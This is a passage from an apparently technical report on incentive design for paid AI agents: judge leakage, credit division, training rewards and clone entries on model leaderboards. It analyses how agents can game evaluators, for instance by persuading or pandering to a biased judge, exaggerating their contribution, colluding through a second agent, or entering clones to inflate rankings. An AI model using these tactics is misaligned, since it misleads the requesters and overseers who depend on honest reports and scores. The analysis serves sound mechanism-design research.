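Stakes discourage frivolous disputes only if the judge's second ruling is reliable. A persuasive but false argument could win both the case and the reward. Hossain and colleagues concede that the judge remains a central point of failure.

When an outside event decides the result, *Evidence Markets* measures the quality of evidence by how far it moves the judge's own forecast. An owner with two agents could exploit this too. One agent's misleading evidence might move the judge from 50% to 70%, and the other's rebuttal might move it back to 50%. Both movements count as positive quality, so the owner could collect both payments and leave the judge no better informed. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how often either trick would work on a current model.

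### One model to read, decide and pay

*Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) gives the model an even larger role. Agents write whatever they like, and one capable model interprets their reports, chooses the outcome and sets the payments.

The main argument for this design is an example in which an ordinary prediction market fails. In terms of the repair, six agents must work out whether two components have matching versions. Three agents each see a clue about the first component, and the other three each see a clue about the second. Each clue is right two-thirds of the time. If each component is equally likely to have either version, a clue about one component alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%. No agent has a reason to trade, so the price never moves. A model that reads all six reports can estimate each component's version and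 compare them.

The majority of three clues is right 74% of the time, and comparing two such majorities gives the right answer only 62% of the time. Della Penna's statement that the six agents together can find the answer with high probability is therefore too optimistic for these numbers. More agents would improve the accuracy.

If the true outcome becomes known, the mechanism pays every agent more when the model's forecast is more accurate. Otherwise, it pays them according to how consistent the model finds their reports. Della Penna proves that honesty is an equilibrium under two conditions. The model must choose nearly the best outcome when reports are honest, and the agents' information must overlap so much that any false report either raises the forecasting error or looks inconsistent with the other reports. The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Della Penna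 calls the conditions "very strong".

Consistency payments run into problems even in the example. Three honest agents with clues about the same component disagree two-thirds of the time, so the model could not treat disagreement as a sign of lying. Agents that all told the same false story would also look consistent.

### Separating the decision from the label

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (July 2026), by the same author, takes a more cautious approach called settlement factorization. The checking agent's report should influence whether the requester accepts the repair, since the requester bought the report for that purpose. But once the requester has decided, the report should have no further influence on the label that determines the checking agent's pay.

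The requester first turns each report into a fixed record of its claims, forecasts and supporting evidence, leaving out persuasive language. It can use every record to make the decision. To pay the checking agent, it needs a label from a source that has not seen that agent's report, such as hidden tests, error logs or another reviewer. Finally, the requester writes any public explanation from the decision and its evidence, so that the explanation cannot change the result.

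Running the same model twice, once to decide and once to evaluate, does not prevent agents from grading themselves if the evaluator sees the paid report or a summary of it, or if the agent can change the evaluator's instructions.

Separation still leaves a problem when the requester's decision determines which outcomes it can observe. If the checking agent predicts failure and the requester rejects the repair, nobody learns whether the repair would have worked, so the agent can recommend rejection to avoid being proved wrong. One known remedy is to give each option some chance of being chosen regardless of the reports, but the requester must then sometimes install a repair that looks bad.

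*Beyond Self-Resolution* also returns to the two-component example, now with $k$ agents per component. The 2024 design needs a lot of overlap between agents to detect lies, but overlap makes each report less likely to affect the common result. Suppose each clue is right 80% of the time and payments range from 0 to 1. The table compares how much an agent can lose by lying when its pay depends on the common result and when it depends on agreement with the other agents who have clues about the same component.

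| Agents per component | Paid on the common result (upper limit) | Paid for agreement with the others |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

With 21 agents, an agent paid on the common result loses almost nothing by lying. Paying it for agreeing with the others preserves its incentive to be honest, because its own report is not part of the label it is scored against. Paying for simple agreement is safe here only because both versions are equally likely and the other agents are honest and make independent errors.

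### The cost of leakage

In practice, the separation may be imperfect. A judge might recognise an agent's writing style or read a file that the agent has edited. *Beyond Self-Resolution* calculates how much of this a payment rule can tolerate.

Let $Y$ be the label that the requester uses, and let $Y^\circ$ be a reference label that the agent's report cannot directly influence once the decision is fixed. The leakage, $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference between the probability that $Y$ falls in a set of labels and the probability that $Y^\circ$ does, over all sets, reports and decisions. For a yes-or-no label, it is the largest difference in the probability of "yes". Let $L$ be the most that changing the label can change the agent's payment when its report and the decision stay the same.

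Moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ from one label to another changes the expected payment by at most $L\varepsilon$. Write $U(h)$ and $U(d)$ for the agent's expected payments from an honest and a dishonest report under the actual label, and $U^\circ(h)$ and $U^\circ(d)$ for the same payments under the reference label. In the worst case, leakage lowers the honest payment and raises the dishonest one:

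$$U(h)\ge U^\circ(h)-L\varepsilon,\qquad U(d)\le U^\circ(d)+L\varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

$$U(h)-U(d)\;\ge\;\big[U^\circ(h)-U^\circ(d)\big]-2L\varepsilon.$$

Honest reporting is therefore still the agent's best choice if every dishonest report would reduce its payment under the reference label by more than $2L\varepsilon$. An agent may also care about the decision itself, as a provider does when it wants its own repair accepted. If a lie could gain it up to $D$ through the decision, the reduction in payment must exceed $D+2L\varepsilon$.

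Two examples with a leakage of 0.1 show how much the payment rule matters. In both, the reference label is "yes" half the time, and the agent knows this.

Under the Brier rule from the previous section, an honest forecast of 50% earns 0.75. If the agent can persuade the judge to answer "yes" 60% of the time by forecasting 60% instead, it earns 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76, a gain of 0.01. Shifting both the forecast and the judge's probability of answering "yes" from 50% by $\varepsilon$ gains $\varepsilon^2$, which is small because the Brier score changes slowly near an honest forecast.

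Suppose the agent receives 1 dollar if it names the right label and nothing otherwise. It must answer "yes" if it thinks "yes" is more likely than not, and "no" otherwise, so an honest agent with a belief of exactly 50% answers "no". If a biased judge answers "yes" 60% of the time whatever the report contains, an honest "no" earns 0.40 dollars on average and a false "yes" earns 0.60. The gain is 0.20, which is exactly $2L\varepsilon$, so no smaller general bound is possible.

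In the second example, the agent gives the report that a biased judge prefers, without influencing the judge. Leakage in this sense includes both influence and bias, but keeping the report away from the judge removes only the influence.

### Why larger payments do not cure leakage

Requesters often respond to weak incentives by raising the stakes. Multiplying every payment by $c$ multiplies the cost of lying under the reference label, which we can call $m$, but it multiplies the effect of leakage too. The condition for honesty becomes

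$$c\,(m-2L\varepsilon)>D.$$

Suppose a provider gains 5 dollars if the requester accepts its repair, with $m=0.3$ and $L=1$. At a leakage of 0.1, the bracket is 0.1, and any multiplier above 50 makes honesty worthwhile. At a leakage of 0.2, the bracket is negative and no multiplier is enough. Larger payments may then strengthen the incentive to game the system. In the example with the biased judge, raising the prize from 1 dollar to 100 dollars increases the gain from gaming from 20 cents to 20 dollars.

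### Random audits

The requester can reduce leakage by auditing some reports against the reference label. If it audits each report with probability $p$, leakage falls from $\varepsilon$ to $(1-p)\varepsilon$. With $m=0.12$, $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and no outside interest in the decision, honesty requires $0.12>0.2(1-p)$, so the requester must audit more than 40% of reports. If an audit costs 10 dollars and an ordinary judgement costs 0.50, the average cost is about 4.30 dollars per report. The agent must not be able to predict or influence which reports the requester audits, or it will be honest only in those.

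The sampling scheme at the end of the previous section avoids this minimum rate. It pays nothing for unchecked reports, so the leaky judge never affects anyone's pay. Even rare checks are then enough, as long as the expert does not read the agent's report first.

### Limiting influence with differential privacy

Audits reduce leakage but do not show how large it originally was. Experiments can show that leakage is at least a certain size, but they cannot set an upper limit, because a trick that nobody has tried might cause more. *Beyond Self-Resolution* therefore uses differential privacy, a guarantee from data protection. An evaluator is differentially private at level $\delta$ if changing the agent's report can multiply the probability of any set of labels by at most $e^\delta$. Leakage is then at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, relative to the label that the same evaluator would produce with a fixed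 placeholder in place of the report.

At $\delta=0.1$, leakage is at most 0.095. When an evaluation has several steps, their $\delta$ values add up, even if later steps depend on earlier ones. For three steps at 0.1 each, leakage is at most 0.26.

The guarantee can also weaken the incentive to be honest. A simple way to reach $\delta=0.1$ for a yes-or-no label is to keep the judge's answer 52.5% of the time and reverse it otherwise. Under the all-or-nothing payment, this cuts both the effect of the agent's influence and the reward for honesty to a twentieth of their original size, so the balance between them does not improve. Privacy is more useful if the requester can limit the influence of the paid report while keeping the rest of the evidence clear, for example by having the judge combine many sources and capping the weight of each.

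Differential privacy also does not remove bias. The judge that answers "yes" 60% of the time regardless of the report satisfies the guarantee perfectly, but an agent can still gain 0.20 by pandering to it. The placeholder version of this judge has the same bias, so honest reporting was not the best strategy under the reference label either.

The same limitation applies to one of the paper's most general results. Della Penna proves that a requester can get a reference label for any evaluator from the evaluator itself, by running it on a report drawn at random from a fixed distribution instead of on the agent's real report. The leakage measured this way is at most twice what the best possible reference would give. This makes leakage measurable in any system, but a requester still needs an outside check to know whether the evaluator is right.

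### Measuring leakage in practice

*Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes an experiment in which researchers hold the decision and all other evidence fixed, change or remove one agent's report, and compare the resulting labels. The paper reports no measurements from a working system.

Wu and Hartline's test in the previous section gives a rough idea of what such an experiment might find. Asking for a slightly higher score raised GPT-4's grades by an average of at least 0.10 out of 1. For some reviews, then, the grade probabilities with and without the request must have differed by at least 0.10. Any single reference label must be at least half that distance from one of the two, so the leakage was at least 0.05. With payments between 0 and 1, the guarantee of honesty would hold only if every lie cost an agent at least 0.10 under the reference label. In the earlier peer-prediction example, reporting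 "clear" without reading the code cost an agent only 0.01.

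## Dividing credit for a joint result

With a reliable label, the requester knows whether the repair works, but not how much of the payment each agent earned. Suppose a working repair is worth 12 dollars. One agent writes it, and two others search for the fault. The writer needs help from only one searcher, and either will do.

Cooperative game theory starts by giving every possible group of agents, or coalition, a value equal to what it would produce without the others. Here the value is 12 dollars for the writer with one or both searchers, and zero for any other coalition.

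### The Shapley value and the core

An agent's share under the Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Agent that completes a working team |
|---|---|
| Writer, searcher A, searcher B | Searcher A |
| Writer, searcher B, searcher A | Searcher B |
| Searcher A, writer, searcher B | Writer |
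| Searcher B, writer, searcher A | Writer |
| Searcher A, searcher B, writer | Writer |
| Searcher B, searcher A, writer | Writer |

The writer completes the team in four of the six orders and each searcher in one. The writer therefore gets 2/3 of the payment, or 8 dollars, and each searcher gets 1/6, or 2 dollars. Let $v(S)$ be the value of coalition $S$, and let $B_\pi$ be the set of agents that join before agent $i$ in the order $\pi$. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ receives

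$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi)\Big).$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ possible orders.

The core consists of all divisions that give every coalition at least its own value. The writer and searcher A could produce the repair by themselves, so together they must receive the full 12 dollars, which leaves nothing for searcher B. The writer and searcher B could also produce it by themselves, which leaves nothing for searcher A. The only division in the core therefore gives all 12 dollars to the writer.

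The Shapley value measures average contribution. It is the only rule that divides the whole value, treats interchangeable agents equally, gives nothing to agents that never make a difference, and adds up correctly across separate jobs. It suits an owner who wants to know which agents are useful. But it pays the writer and searcher A only 10 dollars between them, so as independent companies they could leave and sell the same repair for 12 dollars. The core, which is meant to prevent such departures, gives the searchers nothing because each is replaceable, even though the team needs one of them.

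The core can also be empty. If a second, equally good writer joins, two separate pairs could each produce the repair, and no division of 12 dollars can give both pairs 12. The least core contains the divisions that minimize the deficit, which is the largest underpayment of any coalition. With two writers and two searchers, these divisions give every pair of a writer and a searcher 6 dollars, so the deficit is 6 dollars, or half the total value. Several divisions do this, such as 3 dollars for each agent, or 4 for each writer and 2 for each searcher.

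### Paying the sources of an answer

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses the least core to divide credit among people whose work appears in a model's context window. For example, a model might answer a question by reading 32 web pages, and the platform might share the resulting revenue among the pages' creators. A coalition's value is 1 if its pages are enough to answer the question and 0 otherwise.

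The platform cannot observe these values directly, so it estimates them. It asks a model to answer using only the coalition's pages, then asks it to grade the answer, which takes two model calls per coalition. Let $u(S)$ be the combined share of the creators in coalition $S$, $\hat v(S)$ the coalition's estimated value and $N$ the set of all creators. The least core is the solution to a linear program:

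$$\text{minimise }\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(N)=1\ \text{ and }\ \hat v(S)-u(S)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every coalition }S,$$

where all shares and the deficit $\varepsilon$ are at least zero. If several divisions have the same smallest deficit, Harris and colleagues' egalitarian version picks the one with the smallest sum of squared shares. In the example with two writers, each agent would receive 3 dollars.

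The program has one condition for every coalition, and 32 pages form about 4.3 billion coalitions. Harris and colleagues therefore start with a few coalitions, solve the smaller program and look for a coalition that the resulting division underpays. They add that coalition's condition and solve again, repeating until the search finds no more underpaid coalitions. The search can test coalitions at random or ask a language model to suggest creators who may be underpaid. When each coalition either succeeds or fails, only the smallest successful coalitions matter. The original repair example has two such coalitions, the writer with searcher A and the writer with searcher B.

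Errors in the estimated values can matter even when they are extremely rare. Suppose pages 1 to 16 together answer the question, and no coalition missing any of them can. Giving all the revenue to their 16 creators leaves nobody underpaid, so the true deficit is zero. Now suppose the judge also accepts any coalition that contains all of pages 17 to 32. It is wrong about only one coalition in 65,000, but each half appears to deserve all the revenue. The estimated deficit rises to 1/2, and no division appears better than an equal split between the two halves.

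Harris and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. The deficit can change by at most the judge's average error on randomly chosen coalitions, when they are drawn in whichever way makes that error largest while including each creator equally often. In the example, this limit is about 0.94, far larger than the actual effect.

Random search has a similar weakness. It guarantees, with high probability, that all but a small share of coalitions are underpaid by no more than the least-core deficit. Even with a perfect judge, it would almost never test a coalition containing all of pages 1 to 16. It could stop at an equal split among all 32 creators, which satisfies the guarantee but underpays the deserving half by 1/2.

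In tests with 32 pages per question, the standard method sampled 4,096 coalitions and used 8,192 model calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard web research questions, the new method with random search reached the same deficit of about 0.64 with a median of 2,200 calls. Across tests, it used 3 to 17 times fewer calls than the standard method. When a model proposed the coalitions instead, the median fell to between 64 and 145 calls, but the deficits ranged from 0.51 to 0.80. These deficits ignore the worst 1% of sampled coalitions, because one grading mistake could otherwise determine the result.

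Such high deficits can occur even when the method works. In the researchers' own question set, one complete page could answer each question, and so could a combination of other pages. Two separate coalitions could therefore each earn the whole reward on their own, so any division of it has a deficit of at least 1/2.

Searches guided by a model used fewer model calls than random sampling, but they also changed which creators got paid. Random sampling gave some credit to 72% of irrelevant pages and left out 3.6% of the pages labelled as containing the full answer. The guided searches gave credit to at most 2% of irrelevant pages but left out up to 47% of the pages with the answer. Asking a model for the shares in a single call worked surprisingly well, with an average deficit within about 20% of the sampling method's on BrowseComp-Plus.

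### Shared rewards and leave-one-out credit

A developer that owns all the agents can use each agent's share of the credit to train it instead of paying it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training up to July 2026, but only four were designed for teams of agents.

The simplest approach gives every agent the team's reward. Suppose the repair works 80% of the time when the search agent reads the code and 60% of the time when it writes filler. In a successful run, the search agent gets the full reward either way. Training therefore often reinforces filler, and only a comparison over many runs shows that reading the code is better.

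Leave-one-out credit compares results within each run, subtracting the result the team would have had without the agent from the result it actually had. The search agent gets 0 if the repair works with or without its help, 1 if the repair works only with its help, and −1 if the repair works only without it.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* with a "thinker" that reasons about a mathematics problem and a "solver" that answers it. They measured the thinker's contribution by comparing the pair's answer with one the solver gave alone. They could not measure the solver's contribution this way, because removing the solver leaves no answer to grade.

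Li and colleagues argue that shared rewards encourage free-riding. But they also prove that subtracting the result the solver gets without the thinker leaves the thinker's average training update unchanged. In the idealised method, this leave-one-out credit can therefore make learning less noisy, but it does not change which behaviour training reinforces on average. If a shared reward makes an agent idle, the cause must be noise or some other feature of the training.

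Leave-one-out credit raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for the four models trained with one optimiser. On a smaller contest set, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 25% to 35% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5% to 45%. It also required extra runs, so it used more computation than the shared reward.

Li and colleagues also tried letting the agents rate themselves and each other. These ratings could only slightly adjust a reward based on the correct answer, which limits how much an agent can gain by overrating itself. An agent would still do best to claim most of the credit when it expects success and to pass on the blame when it expects failure.

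### How agents became idle

The idle reasoning agent described at the start of the report shows how a feature of training can reduce an agent's contribution. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of an agent's message by blocking the model's attention to it and comparing the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely changed, the message had little influence. A message that only restates the plan scores low on this test, because the model can still attend to the plan itself.

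Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent came to dominate.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to dividing each run's training signal by its number of turns, which gives a turn in a two-turn run twice the weight of one in a four-turn run. They argue that this favours shorter runs whether or not the runs succeed, but their formula also gives penalties more weight in shorter runs. The division therefore favours idleness only when idle runs succeed often enough.

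Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds a reward for messages that influence the next step. It averages the influence of messages with similar meanings across runs, so that the measure depends less on wording. This measure does not compare coalitions, although Zhang and colleagues call it "Shapley-inspired". Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It rewards a restart if removing that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

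The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024.

| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| One trained agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, prompts only | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, original training | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents did worse than one with the original training, but better than one with Dr. MAMR. The researchers then undid one part of the remedy at a time in the smaller model. Average accuracy on four of the benchmarks fell by 5.1 points when they restored the division, 6.4 when they removed the influence reward and 2.8 when they removed restarts. Fixing the formula therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. The influence reward is also an imperfect measure of credit, because a misleading message can influence the next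 agent as much as a helpful one.

### SHARP's three rewards

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method for a planner that divides a question among workers with tools such as web search. Each agent's reward has three terms, with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The first is 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second is the agent's own credit, which for a worker is the change in the team's result when SHARP masks that worker's contribution. The third is the share of the agent's tool calls that were valid.

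The table shows a worker's total reward if all its tool calls are valid.

| Team's answer | Answer with the worker masked | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Correct | Correct | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Correct | −0.8 |

A worker that made no difference still gets most of its reward from the team's success, but it gets less than a worker the team needed. The planner's credit is the average positive credit of its workers, multiplied by a constant.

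SHARP takes its name from the Shapley value, but it uses leave-one-out credit, which gives different results when agents overlap. Each of the two interchangeable searchers gets 1/6 under the Shapley value but nothing under leave-one-out, because the team still succeeds when either one is removed. When three agents are all essential, leave-one-out gives each the full value, so the credits add up to three times what the team produced.

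*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports that its method, SHARP, improves on single-agent systems by an average of 23.66% and on multi-agent systems by 14.05%. These percentages are relative to the average scores of competing systems built on the same model, Qwen3-8B. Across four research benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 26.33 for the two single-agent systems and 28.55 for the four multi-agent systems, which makes the gains 6.2 and 4.0 points. The best competitor, MATPO, which gives all agents a shared reward, scored 30.81, only 1.75 points below SHARP.

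Most of that lead came from one benchmark, MuSiQue, where SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO 47.00. Crediting only the planner raised the score to 47.60 and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, so the two kinds of credit worked much better together. Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

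Even after training, only 13% of worker calls improved the result, and 4.4% harmed it. The paper suggests that many of the remaining calls may be redundant. But some may have come from workers that could replace one another, and leave-one-out gives such workers no credit.

Any such measure also depends on the answer key, and an error in the key can penalise a worker for a correct report. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The measure rated a worker as harmful for correctly reporting that formal parties did not yet exist. Without that worker, the planner reasoned towards the Democratic–Republicans, a party founded later.

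### Payments that agents negotiate

If leave-one-out credits are used only for training, it is acceptable for them to add up to more than the team earned. Agents with separate owners need a division whose shares add up to what the team earned and that each owner will accept. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets agents negotiate payments among themselves. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others and proposes a payment. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate a final division.

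In one game, an agent must give up 1 point to pull a lever that lets another agent walk through a door and earn 10. Without a transfer of points, nobody has a reason to pull the lever. Together they can gain 9 points, and since the roles are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives each agent 4.5. The agent at the door therefore gives 5.5 points to the agent who pulled the lever.

Agents based on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and cooperated only sometimes with ordinary negotiation. When they considered how their actions affected each other, they cooperated, but the first to reach a deal sometimes took an unfair share. The full method produced divisions close to the Shapley value. In a longer four-player game, agents using ordinary negotiation favoured attacks, which earned them more points, over protecting their teammates. With the full method, they shared the protective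 work.

The formula for the final division computes leave-one-out credit rather than the Shapley value, because for every coalition it averages over, it uses the agent's contribution to the complete team. In the lever game, this would give each agent at least 9 points, although there are only 9 to share. The fair divisions in the experiment must therefore have come from the negotiation or the models' own reasoning.

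The result was less convincing for a simulated software company that built a body-mass calculator. The chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, the officer for two design decisions and the programmer for 45 lines of code and three bug fixes. By Hua and colleagues' own measure of completed work, the officer should have received 5% to 12% and the programmer 31% to 47%.

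Negotiation also creates problems that a developer training its own agents does not face. An agent can exaggerate its contribution, and nothing in the protocol makes an honest estimate its best strategy. The agents also need a way to enforce their agreement, because once the door is open, the agent that has earned 10 points would do better to keep them all.

### The trouble with counterfactual runs

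Finding out what would have happened without an agent usually means running the system again. The number of coalitions to test grows quickly, from seven with three agents to 1,023 with ten. Leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time, needs only one extra run per agent, but it loses information about overlapping contributions.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calculates credit from a single run instead. A language model traces each important statement in the final answer back to the messages that support it. In the repair example, it might find that either searcher's findings alone could support the writer's repair. This is enough to calculate the shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 without running the team again.

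They tested the method on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents working on separate parts.

| Method | Average model calls | Agreement with the exact Shapley ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run every coalition | 95.9 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.8 | 0.58 |
| Trace one run | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| Ask a model for an overall judgement | 13.7 | 0.48 |

This was an easy case, because the agents worked independently. In more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues had no exact answer to compare with. They found that some agents contributed little to the content but could still ruin the result if they made mistakes. An agent's share of the credit for a success is therefore a poor guide to how closely it needs to be checked.

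Removing an agent can also change how the others behave. A repair agent that normally receives a search report may react strangely to a blank one, or start searching for the fault itself. The comparison then measures both the value of the report and the reaction to its absence. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) that more runs do not remove this bias. It is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

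Their method, C3, replaces the message instead of removing it. It draws several messages the agent could have written, runs the rest of the team several times after each, and compares the average results. Suppose four search reports lead to successful repairs 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the time. The other three reports average 42%, so the best report's credit is 33 percentage points.

C3's estimates ranked messages much more accurately than a trained prediction model did. Their correlation with the results of longer tests was 0.69, compared with 0.29 for the model. But the credit for one message is still noisy. If each of four alternatives is run four times and about half of all runs succeed, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a typical error of 0.29, almost as large as the credit in the example. Halving the error would take four times as many runs.

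C3 also measures something different from the Shapley value. A searcher that always writes equally good reports gets zero credit for each one, even if the team would fail without that searcher. This is reasonable for training, where the aim is to find better messages, but it would be a poor way to pay a provider.

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose calculating full Shapley values by replaying a run up to the missing agent's first message, then replacing the agent with silence or a fixed reference model. The replacement affects the result, since an agent that looks indispensable compared with silence can look ordinary compared with another model. Yang, Mallick and colleagues also expect an agent that duplicates another's work to earn almost nothing. That is true under leave-one-out, but under the Shapley value each interchangeable searcher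 still gets 1/6. The next section covers whether an owner gains by splitting one agent into several.

*COSAC* (2026) avoids extra reward calls by fitting a model that adds up the agents' separate effects. Such a model cannot fully represent the two searchers, because each one's value depends on whether the other helped.

All these comparisons require the team to restart from the same point. C3 is exact if the log contains everything that later agents read, but a website or database may have changed since the original run. Zhang shows that without such a restart, text logs may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the hidden state of a server determines whether the checking agent runs its tests, and every repair succeeds. The logs would be the same whether running the tests made success more likely or less likely.

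### Why a fair share may not pay for effort

Even exact shares may not give agents a reason to work. Suppose each of two searches for the fault costs 2.50 dollars and independently has a one-half chance of success. With one search, the team's expected value is half of 12 dollars, or 6 dollars. A second search adds 3 dollars, which is more than it costs, so the team should make both.

Under the Shapley value, a searcher receives 6 dollars if only it finds the fault and 2 dollars if both searchers do. If both search, each of these outcomes has a probability of 1/4, so a searcher receives 2 dollars on average. This leaves it 50 cents worse off for searching, so it does better to leave the work to the other agent. Under the core, the searchers receive nothing when both succeed.

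Leave-one-out credit provides the right incentive here. It pays a searcher 12 dollars when only that searcher finds the fault. That averages 3 dollars, which is what the second search adds. But the writer's credit averages 9 dollars, so the requester would pay the writer and the two searchers an average of 15 dollars in total for work worth 9. Holmström identified this conflict between incentives and budget for hidden effort. A developer training its own agents can ignore the extra 6 dollars, because training rewards aren't paid in money.

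A requester dealing with outside providers could charge the writer a fixed fee of 6 dollars to take part. The fee would balance the budget on average without changing either searcher's incentive to work. But the requester would need to know the chances of success to set the fee, and the writer would lose 6 dollars whenever both searches failed.

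## Copies, split identities and presentation tricks

The rules described so far assume a fixed list of agents. But a provider can enter the same model twice by opening a second account, and a slightly different prompt makes the copy hard to recognise. A rule that is dominant-strategy truthful for a fixed set of agents may then no longer be truthful, because the proof covers only the reports an agent could make under one name. For example, a provider with two checking agents could use one to influence the label that determines the other's pay.

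*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "Sybil attack" for one agent posing as many. Extra names cost little in open markets. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026, but this count gives little indication of how many owners there were.

### A second chance in the ranking

Suppose the requester tries each agent on its own random sample of 25 past faults and hires the one that fixes the most. An agent that can fix 80% of faults will score 80% on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Its owner can improve their chances of being hired by entering a clone, a copy or near-copy presented as a separate agent.

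The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the scores are independent and roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gap is $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so the higher score is on average $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.56 standard deviations, above the mean. In this example, the clone adds about 4.5 points to the owner's best score without improving the agent. Testing every agent on the same faults would reduce the gain, because the clones would then face the same easy or hard faults.

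The same thing happens on public leaderboards. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The gap is unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but an owner could advertise the higher score.

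Singh and colleagues also found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Arena allowed a few companies to publish only their best result. They are less clear about how much this helps, reporting a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study clones that remain on the public leaderboard. They assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to calculate its scores. If models $j$ and $k$ have qualities $R_j$ and $R_k$, a user prefers $j$ with probability

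$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_j}+e^{R_k}}.$$

A clone gives its producer another random draw, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. It also gives every other model a new opponent, which can raise or lower its score. They prove that this new-competitor effect is small when there are many models and votes. Adding a clone therefore helps the producer if the original has a real chance of coming first and the producer has a real chance of losing. With ten equally good models from ten producers, each comes first 10% of the time. If one producer enters five copies of its model instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

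To estimate how much cloning helps in practice, Hays and colleagues took Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true qualities and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The largest gains came in specialised rankings such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and among models with many close rivals. The very best and worst models gained almost nothing. The simulations do not measure how many producers actually clone their models.

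### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each producer to rank its own models before the platform collects votes. The platform estimates scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model its producer ranked above it.

Suppose a producer enters two clones that score 1,069 and 1,052. If it ranked the luckier clone first, both keep their scores. If it ranked the other one first, both get 1,052. Either way, the producer's best score is that of the clone it ranked first. Because it ranked them before seeing any votes, it does no better on average than with a single entry, and the platform doesn't need to identify which models are clones.

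The guarantee is approximate: entering each distinct model once comes within any chosen margin of the producer's best strategy, given enough votes and competing models. The remaining gain comes from the new-competitor effect. Hays and colleagues describe it as shrinking with the square root of the number of votes per pair, but the lemma behind the proof has a second term that shrinks only as the number of models grows. In their simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average, though a few models still rose by about two places.

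If producers rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error in the scores. But a producer may have a reason to rank them incorrectly. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open one but has no chance of leading the overall leaderboard, while the open model could lead the leaderboard for open models. An honest ranking puts the closed model first, so an unluckily low score for that model would lower the open model's score too. The producer therefore benefits from ranking the open model first. One variant of the rule avoids this by correcting scores separately within each leaderboard, but the same two models may then appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another variant ignores the producer's ranking when there are enough votes to separate the models confidently.

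The proofs also assume that users share the same preferences, that every pair of models gets equally many votes and that all models enter at once. Real leaderboards accept new models continually. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that a producer could enter one clone, see its score, and keep adding new clones at the top of its list until one scored well by chance. They leave this problem open. A ban on placing new models at the top would stop the attack, but it would also hold back genuine improvements.

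### Splitting an agent to earn more credit

Extra names can also change how a team divides its reward. Suppose a repair is worth 12 dollars and needs both a writer and a checker. Under the Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over all orders of joining, each gets half. If the writer's owner splits the writer into two agents that are both necessary, each of the three agents gets a third. The owner's share rises from 6 dollars to 8 for the same work.

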